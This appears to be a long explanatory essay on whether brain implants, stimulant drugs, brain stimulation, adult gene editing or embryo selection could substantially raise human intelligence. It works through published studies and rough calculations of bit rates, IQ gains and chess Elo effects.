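The fastest speech implants now produce words faster than an ordinary typist, but about half as fast as a narrator. A healthy person who had brain surgery to get one today would communicate more slowly with it than by speaking.

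The company Synchron threads a small mesh of 16 electrodes through a vein to a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. The signal is weaker as a result, good enough for clicks but not for steering a cursor freely. Its first two patients pointed with an eye tracker, clicked with the implant, and typed 14 and 20 characters a minute.

Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company measured this by playing sequences of tones to sheep and using the implant to identify the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. This shows that the hardware can extract a lot of information from a brain, but the experimenters supplied that information, so the rate doesn't measure how fast the sheep could communicate.

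### Is communication the bottleneck?

Musk's case for Neuralink assumes that people have far more to say than their mouths and fingers can get out. Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that they don't. Their method is to count only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. A typist chooses the next letter, and that counts, but how hard she strikes the key does not. An advanced typist produces two words a second, so

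$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{letters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{letter}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

That number changes surprisingly little in tasks where people take in information without having to act on it straight away, which suggests that slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5.

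The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same survey lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech, in a study of 17 languages, at 39. Matt Angle, the founder of Paradromics, accepts a range of 10 to 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, even though his company sells high-bandwidth implants. Even 50 bits per second is only 1/20,000 of Musk's megabit per second.

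The main objection is that this method leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if you track 14 major joints, allow each one ten positions and sample them ten times a second. This is a fair objection to calling ten bits per second the speed of the whole brain. But the extra information keeps the body upright, and sending it to an AI system wouldn't reveal anything more about what the person wanted the system to do.

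Musk's theory fits input even less well, because people already take in information at high bandwidth through their eyes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 megabits per second, over two million times the rate at which anyone reads. A screen could show a whole book in a minute and the eyes would send every page to the brain, but the reader would understand almost none of it. Apps that flash words one at a time can push people past their normal reading speed, but comprehension drops.

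A higher rate of output also doesn't mean better thinking. A Go board has 361 points, so choosing a move conveys at most 8.5 bits, whether the player is a beginner, a champion or the program AlphaGo. The champion's move is better than the beginner's because of the thinking behind it, which a bit rate doesn't measure.

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya makes a similar argument by comparing humans with bonobos. Bonobos' eyes, ears and hands work at about the same rates as ours, but our brains have different internal circuitry, including a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for language. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," he writes, and he compares adding channels to adding USB ports to a computer without changing its processor.

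If this is right, more electrodes will make implants better at reading what a person is already trying to do, but will do much less to increase how much the person has to express. Jiang separates three quantities that people often lump together as bandwidth: how much data the device can record, how much of it software can interpret, and how much of that the person chose to express. Neuralink's current implant samples 1,024 electrodes about 20,000 times a second, producing about 200 megabits of raw data per second. It can send roughly one megabit per second of that by radio, from which the decoder gets about 10 bits per second of pointing. If bandwidth meant only what the device records, the implant would already far exceed Musk's megabit.

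High-capacity recording is still worth having. Angle compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also objects to the idea that patients should settle for ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could direct a robot by voice, with commands like "Siri: sip beer." Angle replies that many would rather lift the glass themselves. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it is unrelated to keeping pace with AI.

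Musk expects much faster progress. In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, his guesses rose from 100 bits per second to 1,000 and finally to a megabit. Arbaugh had reached about 8 bits per second that year, and the best participants in the January 2026 report reached just over 10. Reaching a megabit from there by the summer of 2029 would take almost 17 doublings in under three years, or one every two months. El Español reported that Musk made a weaker promise on 30 October 2026, that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years." Doubling the present 75 words per minute to match a narrator seems achievable, but vastly exceeding a narrator's speed would require people to have the words ready that quickly.

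### Reading intentions before they become words

The best reply to Zheng and Meister is that they measured only what people expressed. Someone can grasp a plan in a moment and need a minute to explain it, so an interface that read the plan directly might save most of that minute. In 1990, the psychologist R. J. Korba tried to estimate the speed of this silent reasoning. He had people solve short verbal problems in their heads and then spell out their reasoning in full, and arrived at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words per minute. If an implant could capture thought at anything like that rate, Musk's argument would have merit.

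Zheng and Meister think the sense of a rich inner life that can't get out is mostly an illusion, which they name after Musk. Because a person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, they argue, she feels as if she were thinking all of them. Jiang shares much of their scepticism but regards the amount of unexpressed thought as an unanswered empirical question, because all the existing estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies.

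Brain recordings can pick up some of what happens before speech, such as that a person is about to move, which word she is preparing, or that something has struck her as a mistake. Suppose the grid engineer from the control room is looking at a layout that the software has proposed, and her implant detects that something seems wrong to her before she can say what. The software could stop and show her the least certain lines. The signal would carry only a bit or two, but it could still make her a better checker because it would arrive early and she might otherwise have dismissed the feeling.

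It is hard to tell which signals a user intends to send. A word active in her brain's language areas may be one of several she is considering. People also prepare movements and then cancel them, and silently read sentences they don't agree with. Jiang argues that the user must recognise a signal as hers and approve it before it counts as communication, and approval happens at the ordinary pace of human decisions. Prediction can reduce how much she has to approve, so he expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

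A designer could skip the approval step, but the system would then act on its guess about what the user wants, and the more it guesses, the more of the resulting plan comes from the AI. Korba's figure of 4,000 words has the same problem. It measures the length of the full explanation, much of which may not have existed until his subjects wrote it. If an AI wrote the explanation instead, it would have to supply whatever was missing from the original thought.

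### Connecting a brain to more brain

Under Serruya's comparison with USB ports, an interface could still make people faster or smarter if it connected the brain to another processor, as Kurzweil proposes. The machine would take part in the person's thinking instead of waiting for instructions, and the ten-bit limit would matter less because information could move between them without passing through speech or conscious choice.

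The brain already contains a link like this in the corpus callosum, which joins its two halves with about 200 million nerve fibres. Most people have no sense of thinking with two separate organs. In a survey of strong amplification methods, Benson-Tilsen guesses that dense links of this sort would need over a million connections to help much, compared with under ten thousand now. Nobody has an experiment that would confirm this, but the size of the corpus callosum suggests that the number needed is large.

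A brain-computer interface could also connect two people. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in binary from a person in India to others in France. Scalp electrodes read the sender's signals, and magnetic pulses to the back of the head made each receiver see a flash of light for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The rate was about two bits per minute. In 2019 a University of Washington team connected people in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. Two members of each group could see where the falling block had to go, and each sent the third a yes or no on whether to rotate it. The groups averaged 81% accuracy.

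These experiments work without surgery, but the participants could have done the same thing much faster by telephone. The messages also reached the receiver through vision, so the receiver had to notice a flash and interpret it like any other message, which does not resemble sharing a thought.

### How long would a million connections take?

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that pace, getting from ten thousand, Benson-Tilsen's upper figure for today, to a million would take 6.6 doublings, or 49 years. Starting from the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant, it would take more than 70 years.

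The trend has since sped up, mostly because of dense silicon probes. With a doubling time of five years, the two waits fall to about 33 and 50 years. Scientists have already recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse by filming them through a microscope. To do this, they had to alter the mouse's cells to glow when active and replace part of its skull with a window, and they could watch the neurons but not control them.

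Neuralink plans to add channels much faster. McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, an online newsletter, gives the company's roadmap as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, which implies that the number would double every eight months. If Neuralink met those targets and continued at the same rate, it would reach a million channels around the start of 2032.

There is reason to doubt that Neuralink will keep to its plan, because it has missed its targets before. It told investors to expect 11 implant operations in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but carried out 3 and 16, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*. It planned 499 for 2027. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) does report that Musk announced a successor with three times the capability in early 2026, which fits the first step of the plan.

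Surgery is another obstacle. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or 16 per thread. At that density, a million electrodes would need 62,500 threads, each of which displaces tissue and risks tearing a small blood vessel. Scars also form around foreign objects in the brain and can push neurons away from the electrodes. To reach a million, engineers would have to fit far more electrodes on each thread and probably make the threads thinner.

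The electrodes then have to stay in place. Most of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain after the operation, and Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. Neuralink changed its methods, and 18 of the next 20 participants got a better signal, according to Tesla Mag. Paradromics says its implants have recorded reliably in animals for over four years. That's encouraging for a medical device, though a healthy thirty-year-old would need one to last for decades or accept repeated brain surgery.

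Arbaugh's case also suggests that extra electrodes may add little to communication. He reached 8 bits per second with perhaps 100 to 150 electrodes working, and later participants with much better signals have reached just over 10. The comparison is rough, because the players were different and the software had also improved, but Webgrid scores seem to be levelling off near what a person can do with a mouse. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it."

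Merge Labs hopes to avoid the problems of surgery by using ultrasound, which passes through tissue without leaving anything behind. Ultrasound can influence the human brain. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed a focused beam through volunteers' skulls at the brain area that handles touch, and the volunteers became slightly better at telling whether one pin or two was pressing on a finger. In a later Korean study, beams aimed at the visual cortex made some volunteers see flashes.

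Reading brain activity with ultrasound is less advanced, because the skull blurs the returning echoes. A 2024 study avoided this problem by scanning a man who was missing part of his skull after an injury. Surgeons had filled the gap with a plastic plate that ultrasound could pass through. Researchers could tell from the blood flow in his brain whether he was playing a simple video game or resting. Blood flow lags a second or more behind the neurons that cause it, so even a perfect image would be delayed.

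The beams in these experiments were also a few millimetres across, wide enough to cover tens of thousands of neurons at once. Merge Labs hopes to target neurons more precisely with molecules that connect to them, but none of these human experiments used such molecules.

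## How much can drugs, brain stimulation or gene editing improve adult minds?

So far nobody has made healthy adults much smarter with drugs, brain stimulation or gene editing. Stimulant drugs slightly raise scores on some laboratory tests for a few hours. Electrical and magnetic stimulation have produced small gains that other laboratories often fail to repeat. Editing the genes in adult brain cells might do a lot more, but it is still only a proposal.

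School is a good yardstick for these methods because its effect on IQ is unusually well documented. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. In a 2018 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob included only studies that accounted for this. Some adjusted for an earlier IQ score, some looked at what happened when a government raised the school-leaving age, and some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. An extra year of education added one to five IQ points, depending on the method, with an average of about 3.4. The gain seemed to last into old age, though it's unclear how much of it is general ability and how much is skill at the kinds of question IQ tests contain.

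### Stimulants on laboratory tests

Healthy people who take prescription drugs to think better mostly use methylphenidate (Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, which treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or modafinil, which treats narcolepsy. All three increase the activity of dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in motivation.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in rested adults. The studies used many different tests, so they put every result on a common scale:

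$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average on the drug} - \text{average on placebo}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Modafinil had an overall effect of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) and methylphenidate 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. Methylphenidate raised recall by 0.43 SD and sustained attention by 0.42. Modafinil's largest effect was 0.28 SD, on keeping track of changing information in memory.

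The overall effects are gains in things like remembering a list or staying alert through a dull task, and they wear off with the dose. If they were gains in IQ, they would be about two and three points (0.12 × 15 and 0.21 × 15), a little less than the gain from a year of school. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers because the necessary statistics were missing. If disappointing results were more likely to go unreported, the true effects are smaller.

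*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an earlier meta-analysis that put one effect of methylphenidate at 1.4 SD, more than three times the largest effect Roberts and colleagues found. The review still concluded that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep. Dimitris Repantis, who led that meta-analysis, later tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine directly. His 2020 paper with Bovy and colleagues, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, found only a few benefits, which were small and limited to particular abilities.

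Stimulants help tired people more than rested ones. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, distinguish between raising people above their normal level and keeping them at that level in bad conditions, and note that researchers have mostly tested modafinil for the latter. The drug could help a grid crew work through the second night of a blackout, although Mihailov and Savulescu add that naps maintain performance better than modafinil or amphetamine.

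### More effort on harder problems

Most laboratory tests are simple, and a drug that helps with them may not help with difficult work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults a harder task called the knapsack problem. Participants had to choose the most valuable combination of items within a weight limit, given each item's weight and value. The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra item.

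Each participant came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo before attempting eight of these knapsack problems twice each. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill it was. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. On both drugs, they also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. The increases on modafinil were small enough to be chance. Participants found the best answer about half the time with or without a drug, and the average value of their knapsacks fell very slightly on the drugs.

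The drugs seem to have made people less systematic. A common approach is to fill the knapsack with the items that have the most value per kilogram, then look for swaps that raise the total value. On the drugs, participants' first full knapsack shared fewer items with the best possible one, and each later move added less value. Bowman and colleagues conclude that stimulants increased motivation but made the choices more random.

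The drugs' effects also varied between people. Participants who got the most out of each move on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. The study had only forty participants, so this result needs repeating. If it holds up, the experts a control room depends on most would have the least to gain from a pill. Participants' scores on standard laboratory tests didn't predict how the drugs would affect their performance on the knapsack problems, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a meta-analysis of such tests.

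### What a pill is worth in chess

In chess, a rating system called Elo makes it possible to put the effect of a drug on the same kind of scale as the strength of people and machines. It predicts a player's average score per game, *E*, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, from the player's rating advantage *D*:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}} \qquad\text{or, solving for } D,\qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

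Two equal players each score 50%. A player who scores 55% is about 35 Elo points stronger than the opponent, since 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35.

Andreas Franke, Klaus Lieb and colleagues tested stimulants on 39 male tournament chess players in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017). The players' average rating was about 1700, according to Quartz. On four separate days, each man took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played 20 games against the program Fritz 12, set to his own strength, with 15 minutes for all his moves in each game.

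Over all 3,059 games, none of the three drugs had a detectable effect on the players' scores. All three made the men think longer, and they ran out of time more often. When the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo in the remaining 2,876.

Accounts of the trial disagree about the size of the gain. Mihailov and Savulescu put it at three to four percentage points. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, put it at about five, the same as having the white pieces in every game. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, reported that modafinil improved results by 15%, and explained in the comments that this meant going from 50% to 57 or 58%. The formula turns these into rating points:

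| Account | Score, starting from 50% | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Franke's trial, all games | No detectable change | None detectable |
| Mihailov and Savulescu | 53–54% | 21–28 |
| ECNP | 55% | 35 |
| McClain, modafinil | 57.5% | 53 |

Setting aside the games lost on time removes only losses, so it raises a player's score, and raises it more on a drug that causes more of those losses. Suppose a player scores 50 points in 100 games whether or not he takes a drug, but loses four games on time without it and seven with it. Without those games, he scores 50/96 (52.1%) off the drug and 50/93 (53.8%) on it. The drug appears to have helped by 1.7 percentage points, although his results were no better. The researchers also found a benefit when they adjusted for the length of each game, so this may not explain all of it, but the drugs changed the length of the games too.

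On the most favorable reading, the drugs would help in slower games. According to McClain, the researchers concluded that the drugs did not improve players' thinking per minute, only their ability or willingness to think for longer. Mihailov and Savulescu see this as better control of the impulse to move too soon. Chess coaches already teach beginners that control, and a grandmaster who can think about one position for an hour probably doesn't need a drug to achieve it.

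The best human chess player is rated far below the best chess programs. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, still first in the world, a rating of 2804 for December 2026. CCRL (2026), a group that rates chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May list for fast games. The gap is 988 points, or 28 times the 35-point gain. By the formula, Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 150 and lose the rest. If a pill gave him the full 35 points, he could expect to draw about one in 120.

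That calculation is rough, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs. A program's rating also depends on the format. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the newer Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one format with unusual starting positions and 4093 in another. Even if the real gap between Carlsen and the engine were half as large, the pill would close only 7% of it.

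### Stimulating and training the brain

The cheapest form of brain stimulation passes a weak current between two electrodes on the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Mihailov and Savulescu cite a meta-analysis that found a small benefit in healthy people from combining this stimulation with memory training. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on any mental ability, though other researchers objected to how they combined the results.

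Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to produce brief pulses that make neurons fire. In 2014 Jane Wang, Joel Voss and colleagues used it on 16 healthy adults for five days, targeting an area connected to the hippocampus, which forms new memories. The volunteers got better at remembering which word went with which face. Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues tried a similar course of stimulation in 2020. It changed the connections between brain areas but did not improve memory.

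Some of the better results come from older people. Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues reported in 2022 that four daily sessions of rhythmic electrical brain stimulation improved word recall in adults aged 65 to 88, and that the improvement lasted at least a month. The treatment would be valuable for people whose memory is fading, but the study doesn't show that a thirty-year-old would benefit. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that magnetic stimulation might remove something that holds a person back, but doubts that it would raise the limit on insight, because people already have times when they think at their best.

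The limits of brain training are better documented. People improve at the exercises but at little else. In a 2010 study, Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people practise reasoning, memory and attention games online for six weeks. The players got much better at the games but gained almost nothing on other tests, even ones that drew on similar abilities.

The most promising exercise was the dual n-back. The trainee watches a square jump around a screen while listening to letters, and has to say whether each position or letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues found in 2008 that a few weeks of this raised scores on a reasoning test. But people who know they are being trained may try harder on the final test, so a fair comparison group should also do some training. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on memory training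 in 2016 and found no convincing gain in reasoning when the comparison group had also trained. School does seem to raise IQ, but it takes roughly a thousand hours a year.

### A prosthesis for memory

Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a much larger effect in 2018, using electrodes inside the brain. Their volunteers had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to find where their seizures began. Each volunteer saw a picture, waited, and then tried to pick it out from several others.

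When the hippocampus stores a memory, activity passes from area CA3 to area CA1. The researchers recorded both areas and built a mathematical model that predicted CA1 firing from CA3 firing in trials where the volunteer went on to remember the picture. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the model's predicted pattern. Short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37%, and memory in a later test improved by 35%.

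In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues published a follow-up with 14 epilepsy patients that had more mixed results. This time they tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or tools, by using a fixed stimulation pattern for each kind. Stimulation changed performance in about 22% of cases, sometimes for the worse. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed performance in almost 40% of cases.

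All of these volunteers were patients, and many people with this kind of epilepsy already have memory problems, so the results may not carry over to a healthy brain. The device helps people remember pictures, which a healthy person could photograph instead, and it does not help them reason about what they remember.

### Editing the genes in an adult brain

In December 2023, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman proposed a more ambitious method in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Geneticists have linked many DNA variants to intelligence, each of which shifts IQ by a fraction of a point. GeneSmith and kman suggested sending gene-editing molecules into an adult's brain to replace hundreds of less favourable variants with better ones.

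A simple way to estimate the gain is

$$\text{gain} \approx \sum_i b_i \times e_i \times a_i$$

where *b* is the number of IQ points that a variant adds when someone is born with it, *e* is the share of brain cells in which the edit succeeds, and *a* is the share of the benefit that an adult can still get. Take 500 variants worth 0.2 points each. Someone born with all of them would gain 100 points, if the effects simply add up. If the edits reach half the cells, and 30% of the benefit is still available in adulthood, the gain is 15 points. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly a large genetic effect can shrink. The formula may also be too generous, since it assumes that a brain with half its cells edited gets half the benefit.

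Delivery limits *e*. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a barrier around its blood vessels keeps most large molecules out. Gene therapists often use a harmless virus as a carrier, but the virus is so small that they may have to split an editor between two of them. After one dose, the immune system recognises the virus, which makes a second dose difficult. Fatty particles are easier to give repeatedly, but most end up in the liver.

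Editing errors are a bigger problem with hundreds of edits than with one. The original CRISPR method cuts through both strands of DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut badly. Newer editors can change individual letters without cutting both strands, but they still make mistakes. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of doing harm, 500 edits would leave about 39% of cells with at least one harmful error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The brain replaces few if any of the neurons it loses, and a bad edit in one of its other cells, which can still divide, might start a tumour.

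Age limits *a*, partly because some of the genes involved help to build the brain before birth, by controlling how many neurons form and where they settle. Changing such a gene in an adult does nothing for neurons already in place. Benson-Tilsen adds that some periods of easy learning have ended by adulthood and that some damage has already built up. Allowing for these limits and for the cells that the edits would miss, he puts an optimistic ceiling on the method at 2 or 3 SDs.

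That would be 30 to 45 IQ points, though it is a guess about a treatment nobody has tried. A gain of that size would be roughly ten times or more the overall effects that Roberts and colleagues found for stimulants, but well short of the seven SDs he wants.

Researchers have done parts of what raising adult intelligence by gene editing would require. In 2025, Alexander Sousa and colleagues used viruses to carry a gene editor into the brains of newborn mice with a mutation that causes seizures and paralysis. They corrected up to about half the copies of the gene in the cortex, and the mice had fewer seizures and lived longer. The same year, doctors in Philadelphia announced that they had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a dangerous liver disease with an editor made for his particular mutation. Surgeons have also treated children with a rare enzyme deficiency by injecting a virus into part of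 the brain to add a working gene, without editing the existing ones. Each of these treatments dealt with one gene whose failure was doing severe damage, whereas raising a healthy adult's intelligence would require hundreds of changes that each do very little.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

We have a general reason to be suspicious of any easy way to make people smarter. If a small change to the brain's chemistry raised intelligence without any drawback, mutations that caused the change should have appeared many times among our ancestors and spread. Benson-Tilsen calls this "Algernon's law," after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically increased intelligence doesn't last. In his version, any change that evolution could have made to human brains but didn't was, on balance, useless or harmful to reproductive success. So a change that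 does raise intelligence either has a drawback elsewhere or is one that evolution couldn't have made.

In 1999, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. Two years later, Min Zhuo's laboratory found that mice altered in the same way were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

The law has several exceptions. Some drawbacks that mattered during human evolution may no longer matter. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain that used more could have been fatal in a famine, but most people today could eat more. People may also accept a trade that natural selection would not favor, such as having fewer children in return for a better mind. Engineers can also use materials that were unavailable to evolution, including metal wires, so the law is not an argument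 against implants.

Gene editing could improve on evolution mainly because new mutations keep appearing and natural selection removes the mildly harmful ones slowly, so everyone carries some. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people could select against them more strongly than nature does. This wouldn't require redesigning the brain, because some people already have more favourable combinations of variants than others. However, some variants linked to intelligence may have unnoticed drawbacks.

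Algernon's law is a stronger objection to stimulants. They increase the activity of chemicals that the brain already makes and regulates, and a mutation could easily have done the same. In the knapsack trial, people on stimulants tried harder but chose less carefully, which is the sort of trade-off we would expect from the law. The objection is weaker for gene editing, but editing an adult's genes comes after most of the brain's development is over. An edit made in an embryo could reach every cell and act throughout childhood.

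## How much could embryo selection or editing add to the next generation?

Couples who conceive by IVF, in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a dish, can now pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. Choosing the top embryo probably adds between one and seven points, depending on how many embryos the couple has and which estimate you use. Stronger germline methods, which would repeatedly select or edit the cells that a child comes from, could in theory add 50 points or more. Nobody can yet use these methods to produce a healthy human baby, and any child born this way would still take years to reach adulthood.

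### How a polygenic score works

To estimate the small effects of the thousands of DNA variants that influence intelligence, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check each variant in turn to see whether carriers do slightly better or worse. A polygenic score adds up the estimates for one person:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where *x* is the number of copies of variant *i* that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *w* is its estimated effect.

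Researchers rate a score by *R*², the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Its square root, *r*, is the correlation between score and IQ. If a score explains 12%, *r* is about 0.35, and someone one SD above average on the score has an expected IQ of about 105 (100 + 0.35 × 15). But IQs among people with that score would still have an SD of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

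Ranking embryos is harder than ranking strangers because a couple's embryos are siblings, whose scores have only about half the variance found in the population. Scores also predict less accurately among siblings. Parents who carry variants linked to doing well at school tend to have more money and education, and their children get both the variants and the advantages. Among strangers, the score's accuracy partly reflects those advantages. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only the variants' own effects help the couple choose between them.

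*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* measured this loss of predictive power in fraternal twins from England and Wales, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings. Among unrelated 25-year-olds, each extra SD of polygenic score went with 0.30 SD more general cognitive ability, but between twins it went with only 0.15 SD more. For adult height, the two figures were 0.61 and 0.53, so the loss is much greater for intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that testing scores on siblings is especially important for embryo companies, because they only compare genomes from the same family.

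### The best of ten embryos

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos. Their predicted IQs scatter around the couple's average in a bell curve, with an SD of 15 × √(*R*²/2), where the 2 is there because siblings have half the variance. The expected gain from choosing the top one is

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

where *Eₙ* is how many SDs the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With ten embryos and a score that explains 12%, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.06, or about 5.7 points. With a score that explains 5%, it is about 3.7.

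Many embryos never become babies. If the top embryo fails, the clinic transfers the second, and so on down the list. Suppose each transfer has an even chance of a live birth. The baby then comes from the top embryo half the time, from the second a quarter of the time, and so on, which replaces 1.54 with

$$\tfrac12(1.54)+\tfrac14(1.00)+\tfrac18(0.66)+\dots \approx 1.12$$

The table applies that loss and then halves the result, to match the drop in accuracy between the twins.

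| Expected gain in IQ points, ten embryos | Score explains 12% | Score explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before losses | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Half of transfers fail | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Score is also half as accurate between siblings | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. According to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento* (2026), many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle. Choosing among three with the 12% score gives a gain of 3.1 points before any of these losses.

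Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that a couple selecting for education could add about ten months to their child's schooling by choosing from ten embryos, but would need 1,000 embryos to add another ten months.

### Why the published estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement about choosing the best of ten comes from different assumptions about the score.

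| Estimate | Assumption | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Near-complete knowledge of genetic effects | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Full knowledge of common variants | 9 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | Scores available at the time | about 3 |
| The Infinitesimal | Best possible score between siblings | 6 |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | The company's own score | about 7 |

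The highest figure comes from *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, in which Shulman and Bostrom (2014) also calculated gains of 4.2 points from the best of two embryos and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. They assumed that the IQ differences parents can select on among one couple's embryos have an SD of 7.5 points. By the formula above, that requires a score explaining half of all variation in IQ, which nobody had in 2014 or has now. Even so, they expected selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, the writer Gwern Branwen assumed that common variants could explain about a third of the variation.

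Karavani, Zuk and colleagues were less optimistic because they used real polygenic scores. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), they put the typical gain at about 2.5 IQ points. They also looked at 28 large families with grown children to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

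Scores have improved since then. In September 2026, the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points," according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026). That is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents without the test would pick one more or less at random. Compared with an average embryo, the company's own figures give a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos and 5 from five. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. If that is right, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points, which matches the company's figure for ten embryos.

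That 19% includes a correction for random error in the test. The company checked its score against a 13-question reasoning test in UK Biobank, a British health database. Someone who takes the test twice can get quite different results. This error makes the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is, so researchers estimate how strong the link would be if the test had no error.

Herasight, a competitor, makes the same correction. It reports that a one-SD difference in its score between siblings predicts a difference of 0.36 SD on the test, or 0.46 SD in underlying ability after correction. For ten embryos, the correction raises the gain from 5.8 points to 7.4. This is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than a score on a test that takes a few minutes, but the correction accounts for more than a fifth of the final figure. It may also explain why Nucleus's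 claim exceeds The Infinitesimal's upper limit, which assumes that a score could explain at most 14% of the variation in measured IQ between siblings.

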